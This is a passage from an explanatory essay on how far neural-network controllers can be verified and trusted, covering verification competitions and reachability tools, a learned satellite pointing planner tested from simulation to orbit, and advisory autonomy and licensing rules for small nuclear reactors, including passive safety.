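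An annual competition shows how far the field has advanced since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, which still included ACAS Xu but also an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate limits on a network's outputs quickly, and combines this with branch and bound. Tools gained ten points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The heavy penalty makes sense because a verifier that wrongly declares a network safe can be worse than no verifier.

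A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because the set of inputs and the type of network also matter. For vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network, the organisers accepted versions with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The property to be proved was that changing every pixel by at most 1/255 of its range would not change the network's answer. These networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so an answer proved to be stable could still be wrong.

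Camera-guided controllers raise a further problem, because nobody can specify every image that a camera might record. One group of problems in the competition involved a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its designers added a second network that generates camera images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then only has to consider ranges of those four numbers. This makes a proof possible, but the proof covers only scenes that the second network can generate. If that network's training images contained no fog, the proof gives no assurance about taxiing in fog.

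### Networks inside a control loop

A controller's output changes its next input, so engineers also need to follow the network and the plant together over time. Verification tools do this by repeatedly calculating every command the network might give for the current set of states, then every state the plant might reach under those commands. Each result is made slightly too large to avoid missing a possibility, and the excess carries into the next calculation. If every step enlarged the set by 10%, it would be about 45 times too wide after 40 steps.

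Sasaki and colleagues report a 2026 comparison of four tools on 12 problems of this kind. One tool, CORA, developed at the Technical University of Munich, proved the required property in 14 of the 23 variants it was run on, found a violation in seven and could not decide two.

| Problem | Period covered | CORA's result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another that slows suddenly | 5 s | Proved | 3 s |
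| Quadrotor rising to a set height | 5 s | Proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | Proved | 412 s |
| Same robot task, training for robustness | 6 s | Proved | 2 s |
| Simple model of an aeroplane | 2 s | Violation found | 7 s |
| Spacecraft approaching another to dock | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |

The docking controller behaved well in ordinary simulations, but the calculated set of possible states grew too large to be useful. A verification method that works over shorter periods can therefore fail over a few dozen steps. This failure does not mean that the controller is unsafe or that no other tool could verify it.

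The results for the two robot controllers suggest that designers can partly address this problem by training controllers in ways that make them easier to verify. Engineers trained one on individual states and the other on sets of nearby states, and CORA verified the second about 180 times as fast.

The result of a proof can also depend on the conditions it assumes. CORA verified a pole-balancing controller only after the range of starting values was cut to 40% of the original in each of four dimensions, leaving less than 3% of the original set. Another problem involved an aircraft that follows advice to climb or descend to avoid a collision. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved that it would avoid the other aircraft if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same networks and initial descent rate, CORA found a violation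 if the pilot always chose the worst permitted acceleration.

### A learned planner in orbit

Proofs of this kind remain impractical for a complex spacecraft, so engineers rely mainly on increasingly realistic tests. Hobbs and colleagues, most of whom work at the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, follow one learned controller from simulation to orbit. They describe a "trust gap" in which engineers distrust autonomous systems that have had too few tests, and this distrust stops them from allowing more.

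The controller was a neural network on a small satellite, a 6U CubeSat, in low Earth orbit. It had to point a sensor in a chosen direction and keep it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The network chose a series of directions, and conventional software drove the reaction wheels to turn the satellite towards them.

The team trained the network on a textbook model of the satellite's motion and tested it on the same model, using adaptive stress testing and other methods. They then tested it in a more detailed simulation. Next, they ran the network on the same type of processor as the satellite's, connected to the simulation. In the last ground tests, the network's commands also passed through a copy of the satellite's attitude-control board.

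| Stage | Number of tests | What the stage added |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook simulation | Thousands | Many different starting conditions |
| Processor tests | 10 | Real computing delays and message formats |
| Hardware tests | 8 | Real control electronics |
| Orbit | Flight test on one satellite | The real satellite and its surroundings |

The processor tests found an error in how the software calculated the directions. They also showed that the network was giving commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. Thousands of simpler simulations had not led the team to fix either problem, which suggests that realistic tests are worth running even in small numbers. But a few tests provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if all eight hardware tests had passed and were representative of the flight, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 31%.

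In orbit, the satellite turned its sensor aside as the Sun approached and stayed outside the forbidden zone. Its behaviour closely matched all three types of ground test, and the attitude error was usually below five degrees. The team ran these comparisons after the flight using the satellite's actual starting conditions, which is a fair way to check the simulators but easier than predicting the flight.

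The team also applied its watchdog to the flight data. The watchdog is a statistical model, fitted to simulations, that predicts whether the satellite will meet its pointing requirements. After about 1,250 seconds, the satellite was pointing more than 30 degrees away from its target because it was avoiding the Sun. The watchdog's prediction had started to fall about 350 seconds earlier, which could be enough time for a satellite to switch to another controller.

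This is encouraging evidence that a watchdog fitted on the ground can work on data from space. But the satellite lost its target because two known requirements conflicted, and the network handled the conflict as its designers intended. The watchdog also rated the scenario as familiar. The team had not yet injected faults such as a broken sensor or actuator into the hardware tests, and it left the safety guardrail results for a later paper. The flight therefore shows that a planner trained in simulation worked in orbit under expected conditions, but it provides almost no evidence about unanticipated ones.

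A controller from the University of Würzburg in Germany had a more direct role. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its neural networks controlled a satellite's attitude at a low level, choosing the commands to the reaction wheels and to magnetorquers, which turn a satellite by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field. Such a network depends more heavily on an accurate simulation of the actuators, since there is no conventional controller between them to correct small errors. However, engineers with access to the low-level commands can apply a safety filter to them, whereas guardrails that act only on the planned directions tend to intervene more often than necessary.

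Both teams chose attitude control partly because it is a comparatively safe place to start. Hobbs and colleagues consider the risks to power and communication manageable. A small test satellite usually has time to recover from pointing the wrong way, but the loss of Hitomi shows that the risk is not always small.

NASA used a generative model to plan some of the Perseverance rover's drives on Mars, and people on Earth checked the plans before the rover carried them out. Checking a plan is much easier than verifying a planner in advance, because the checkers have to establish only that one route is safe, not that the model would never suggest a dangerous one. The rover can also stay parked while they work. But the check depends on what the team knows about the terrain. The model could plan a route across soft sand that looks like firm ground, and the checkers could approve it.

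## How far can a nuclear reactor run itself?

Like the people who check Perseverance's routes, reactor operators make most of the important decisions themselves. Wood, Upadhyaya and Floyd (2017), in *An autonomous control framework for advanced reactors*, report that no operating nuclear power plant had autonomous control at the time. They use "autonomous" only for systems that can diagnose a problem and decide how to respond, and they call a plant's fixed control loops "automated".

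### Distance and staffing

Reactors need autonomy most in deep space. NASA once studied a probe to three of Jupiter's moons that would have carried a reactor, because solar panels and existing radioisotope generators could not supply enough power. Radio signals take more than half an hour to reach Jupiter, and a planet or moon can block them. Nobody could repair the reactor or recalibrate its sensors, and limits on launch weight would allow few spares. Wood and Upadhyaya point out in *An Approach to Autonomous Control for Space Nuclear Power Systems* that it might also be impossible to restart the reactor after a shutdown.

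They therefore put the mission ahead of protecting the reactor. After a disturbance, their controller would usually reduce power instead of ordering a scram. Mission control or the spacecraft could loosen or switch off the protective limits if a critical manoeuvre needed power. JPL makes a similar choice when it disables fault monitors during critical events. This choice would be much harder to defend on Earth, where a damaged reactor can harm people nearby.

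On Earth, the main reason to automate a reactor is cost. A small modular reactor generates less than 300 MW of electricity and is mostly factory-built, then taken to the site by truck or train. Wood and colleagues put staffing at American nuclear plants at roughly one operations or maintenance worker for every two megawatts. At that ratio, a 20 MW microreactor could have ten such workers. But a week has 168 hours, so keeping one control-room post filled takes at least four people, and two posts would take at least eight of the ten.

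Regulations also set a minimum number of licensed operators for each reactor, mainly so that enough people are there to respond to an accident. This makes a site with several small reactors expensive to run. A reactor that supplies an isolated community may also have few qualified people living nearby.

### What existing plants automate

The table groups the functions in Wood and colleagues' framework under five headings.

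| Function | What existing plants automate | What autonomous control would add |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Single loops and, in a few plants, coordination between them | Switching between all operating modes, from start-up to shutdown |
| Monitoring | Comparing measurements with fixed limits | Checking the health of sensors, equipment and the controller itself |
| Diagnosis | Little, because operators interpret the readings | Identifying parts that have failed or soon will |
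| Decision | Mainly fixed responses, such as a scram | Choosing a response that suits the plant's condition |
| Reconfiguration | Little | Changing to other sensors, actuators or control methods |

The Oconee plant in South Carolina has some of the most advanced controls in service, but its digital system still follows a traditional control strategy. A master controller uses the desired reactor power to set targets for several control loops at once.

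The framework arranges the new functions in layers. Sensors and actuators are at the bottom, with control and diagnostic programs above them. The next layer checks signals and commands and looks for parts that are about to fail. A command layer can then change how the plant is controlled. At the top, human operators set the goals, and designers can let them block or reverse the software's actions. Planning should be easier than for a rover, because a reactor has far fewer permitted states and can usually return to a known safe one.

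Wood and colleagues describe two faults. In the first, a temperature sensor's reading differs from those of its duplicates or from a model's prediction. Once the software confirms the fault, it switches to a duplicate or estimates the reactor's power from the number of neutrons, which may require a different control method. In the second, the mechanism that moves a control rod becomes sluggish. To reduce the demands on the mechanism, the software controls power by adjusting how heat is removed from the core, for instance by changing the density of the coolant.

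A separate limitation system would keep the plant within conditions that engineers had analysed. Like a safety filter, it would override unsuitable commands and reduce power before the plant reached the limit that triggers a scram.

Wood and colleagues want an autonomous nuclear plant to handle unanticipated events with little supervision. But they think the first small reactors can realistically handle only anticipated faults, using some responses that engineers have prepared in advance. They accept that fault management depends on how well designers can foresee the range of faults. Their framework allows for responses to unforeseen faults but does not include a method for finding those responses.

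### One pump fault from detection to advice

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) implements several of these functions in working software. A team led by North Carolina State University received $3.4 million from the US Department of Energy to develop it. One of its aims is a smaller operating staff, according to Reuters Events' *Researchers develop AI to cut staff costs for advanced reactors*. NAMAC advises an operator, who decides whether to follow the advice.

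It relies on digital twins, which are models that reproduce part of a reactor's behaviour while the reactor runs. NAMAC's main twins are neural networks, and the team trained them on simulations of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), an American reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Two pumps push the sodium through its core. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) follows one simulated fault:

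1. The first pump starts to slow down and will reach half speed after 50 seconds.
2. Ten seconds into the fault, the simulation pauses and NAMAC receives the sensor readings. No sensor measures the hottest point in the fuel, so a diagnosis twin estimates its temperature from the temperature of the sodium in three places.
3. NAMAC lists possible responses. Each combines a new speed for the second pump with a fuel temperature at which to start speeding it up.
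4. A prognosis twin predicts the highest temperature that the fuel would reach under each response.
5. NAMAC recommends the response that keeps the fuel furthest below its limit of 685°C, which is to raise the second pump to 150% of its normal speed at once.
6. If the operator accepts, the simulation resumes. A discrepancy checker then compares the predicted temperature with later estimates and orders a scram if they differ too much.

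NAMAC predicted a peak of 664.1°C, and the simulated fuel reached 655.5°C. When the operator ignored the advice, the fuel reached 698.8°C about 54 seconds after the fault began.

The advice was good, but the test was easy. The team had trained the diagnosis twin on 1,024 simulations of the same pump fault, using the same simulator as in the test. The team also assumed accurate sensors and no delay in detecting the fault, and the pause meant that NAMAC's computing time did not count. Even so, the diagnosis was off by up to 13°C, more than half of the predicted safety margin of 20.9°C.

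### Faults outside the training cases

The team then changed how quickly the pump slowed. At the rate used in training, NAMAC correctly predicted whether the fuel would stay below its limit. When the pump slowed more gradually, NAMAC wrongly classed a few safe outcomes as unsafe, which might lead to an unnecessary shutdown. When the pump slowed faster, NAMAC classed a significant share of unsafe outcomes as safe. An operator who trusted those predictions would have kept running a reactor that needed to be shut down. The team left the discrepancy checker out of these tests.

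In *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (2021), Lin, Athe and colleagues replaced the neural networks with recurrent ones, which take recent history into account. They trained the old and new diagnosis networks on pumps that lost half of their normal torque (turning force), then tested them on pumps that lost three-quarters. The old network's mean squared error rose from 2.57 to 23.33, while the new one's fell from 1.94 to 1.41.

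The new network was also more sensitive to noise. Lin and colleagues added random noise of 0.1%, or about 0.4°C, to the temperature of the sodium leaving the core. On the training cases, this raised the old network's squared error only from 2.57 to 3.10 but the new one's from 1.94 to 192.76, so the new network's typical error in estimating the fuel temperature grew from about 1.4°C to about 14°C. The new network responds more strongly to how quickly a reading changes, so a little noise can look like a real trend. Lin and colleagues report that a version with four inputs coped with noise and sensor drift in other tests.

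The complete NAMAC system was also tested on 46 pump faults of different speeds and sizes. On average, it predicted the effects of its advice accurately enough in 96% of cases, and the scores it used to rank responses were accurate enough in 67%. The errors grew most when a pump lost all its torque, because sodium can then flow backwards through the weaker pump.

The discrepancy checker is supposed to catch such errors, but its settings were loose. It allowed a difference of 10%, a threshold Lin and colleagues chose only for demonstration. For the fuel, that is about 61°C, and the fuel's normal peak temperature of 606°C is only 79°C below the limit. In the main demonstration, the first check came 90 seconds after the fault began, and in the 2020 example the unprotected fuel had already passed its peak temperature by then. The checker compares the reactor's power with a direct measurement,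 but for fuel temperature it uses the diagnosis twin's estimate, so a bad sodium sensor could make that comparison unreliable.

The scoring of responses needs similar care. The 2021 version gives points for keeping fuel temperature, reactor power and pump torque close to normal, with equal weight for all three. A response loses ten points for one second with the fuel above its limit, the same as for one second with the power more than 20% from normal. The recommended response in the demonstration kept the fuel well below the limit, but a real controller should treat such a limit as a constraint that it may not break to gain power. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores and weights need more study.

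### Who has authority to act?

Other projects also stop at advice or prediction. Idaho National Laboratory's *Design of Risk Informed Autonomous Operation for Advanced Reactors* (2025) applies a Markov decision process, a method that chooses actions for their expected long-term value, to a household water heater with two loops. When a pipe breaks, the software has to balance staying within the safety limits against keeping the heater running.

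The same project estimates whether a worn part will survive until a planned date. Inspectors measure the damage so far, D₁, and a model predicts the further damage, D₂. The part fails when the total exceeds 1:

probability of failure = P(D₁ + D₂ > 1)

Suppose D₁ is 0.6 and the prediction for D₂ follows a bell curve with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance of failure is then about 7%, which an operator can weigh against the cost of stopping early. But the 7% doesn't include any kind of damage that the model omits, such as an unexpected form of corrosion.

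A digital twin has also run alongside a real reactor. Power Magazine's *Idaho Digital Twin Project Trailblazing for Nuclear* describes a 2023 twin that predicts the behaviour of a research reactor with a thermal power of only five watts. A twin from Argonne National Laboratory can recommend corrective actions, but Process Excellence Network's *US builds digital twins for nuclear reactors to enhance safety & efficiency* presents automated management as a later possibility.

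| System | What it ran on | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| NAMAC, 2020 and 2021 | Simulated reactor | Operator, though the checker could order a scram |
| Idaho National Laboratory, 2025 | Example of a household water heater | Operator, with advice from the software |
| Idaho digital twin, 2023 | Real five-watt research reactor | Operators, while the twin monitors and predicts |

None of these projects put a neural network or a language model in charge of a power reactor. The research reactor produces less heat than a kettle, so running it does not test how a controller would handle overheating fuel.

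### What American rules allow

Most American reactors operate under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which was written for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary alternative for advanced reactors of any type. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that Part 53 makes probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do, central to a licence application. A company that wanted to replace operators with software would presumably have to estimate how often the software fails, but testing cannot establish that a failure rate is very low.

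The NRC has proposed but not yet adopted a more permissive rule, Part 57, for small reactors that companies could build in large numbers (*Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, 2026). The NRC says applicants could include features and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation, and staffing rules would reflect the smaller role of operators. According to the newsletter article *NRC Part 57*, a single licensed operator could in theory run a whole fleet remotely.

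These provisions may change. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026), the NRC asked the public specific questions about remote and autonomous operation and accepted comments until 15 June 2026. *Part 57*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that argues for lighter rules for low-risk reactors, lists the assumptions behind autonomous operation among the points that will decide whether the rule works.

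Part 57 would cover only reactors with limited potential for harm. A reactor could contain at most ten tonnes of nuclear fuel material, and an accident must not expose a person at the site boundary to more than 1 rem. That is 1,000 times the average dose people received from the Three Mile Island accident.

A limit on the consequences of an accident is attractive for autonomous control because it can hold whatever the software does. How far it holds depends on how it is calculated. Under one permitted method, the applicant assumes a hypothetical accident severe enough to cover all others. Under another, the applicant analyses the worst credible accident and leaves out physically unrealistic assumptions. This second method requires someone to decide which mistakes by an autonomous controller are credible, and the analysis may omit a mistake that nobody anticipated.

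In October 2026 the NRC completed a separate rule on demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls it the first major change to reactor rules under the 2025 executive order that also led to Part 57. This implies that Part 57 was not yet final. Companies can now use evidence from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have tested, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards. No commercial microreactor is operating anywhere in the world, according to *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules*, a 2026 article reposted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. In August the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion for microreactors at military bases. Such projects could provide the first operating experience with autonomous control, if their builders include it.

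### Leaving safety to physics

Designers can also make a reactor limit its own power without software. In EBR-II, a rise in temperature reduces the power, partly because hotter materials expand and let more neutrons escape. Engineers call it passive safety when physical effects such as expansion and natural circulation protect a reactor without pumps, generators or people.

A simplified calculation shows how much it can help. Sodium normally warms by about 100°C as it passes through EBR-II's core. Let p be the reactor's power and f the flow of sodium, both as fractions of normal, so the sodium warms by 100p/f degrees. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the power falls by 0.5% of its normal value for each degree of extra warming:

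p = 1 − 0.005 × (100p/f − 100)

which gives

p = 1.5/(1 + 0.5/f)

| Flow | Power | Warming of the sodium | Warming if power stayed at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100°C | 100°C |
| 50% | 75% | 150°C | 200°C |
| 10% | 25% | 250°C | 1,000°C |

The sodium enters at 344°C. With only a tenth of the normal flow, the reactor's power would fall and the sodium would leave at about 594°C, well below its boiling point of roughly 880°C. If the power stayed constant, the sodium would boil. This protection doesn't need a sensor to detect the fault, and it works the same way whether a pump has broken, a cable has burned or a controller has sent a bad command.

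This makes passive safety unusually good protection against unanticipated causes. It also leaves engineers less software to verify, which matters because proofs about neural networks remain limited to small problems. The NRC wants Part 57 to attract designs with large margins for heat and shutdown.

Passive protection still depends on physical assumptions. The calculation ignores delays and decay heat. The feedback cannot reduce decay heat, so the reactor needs a working path to remove it. Natural circulation fails if debris blocks the channels or the coolant leaks away. The feedback can also raise the power. If the sodium entered 20°C colder than normal, the same formula would give a power of about 107%.

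### What autonomy could add

A reactor that shuts down to protect itself stops supplying electricity. Other plants on a large grid can make up the loss, but an emergency shutdown could black out a remote town that depends on one reactor. Wood and colleagues want to limit disturbances early so that fewer end in a shutdown. They also argue that a simple, highly reliable controller is of limited value if it cannot adapt after the plant has degraded.

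NAMAC's pump example is mainly about availability too. A timely scram should also have kept the fuel below its limit, but it would have stopped the reactor, while increasing the flow from the healthy pump kept it running. If NAMAC's advice is wrong and an independent protection system still works, the usual result is an unnecessary shutdown, which is a reasonable risk to accept with learned software. The risk is much greater if the software can also relax the protective limits, as Wood and Upadhyaya propose for space reactors.

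Autonomy and passive safety can therefore work together. Suppose one operator supervises 30 identical microreactors, and a storm or a shared software fault disturbs all of them at once. If each needs 20 minutes of attention, the last will wait almost ten hours, in a queue like the one the driverless taxis in San Francisco faced. Better diagnosis could shorten the queue by letting some reactors recover without help, unless the diagnostic software has the shared fault. Passive safety would have to protect the others, without any decision from software or people, until the operator reached them.
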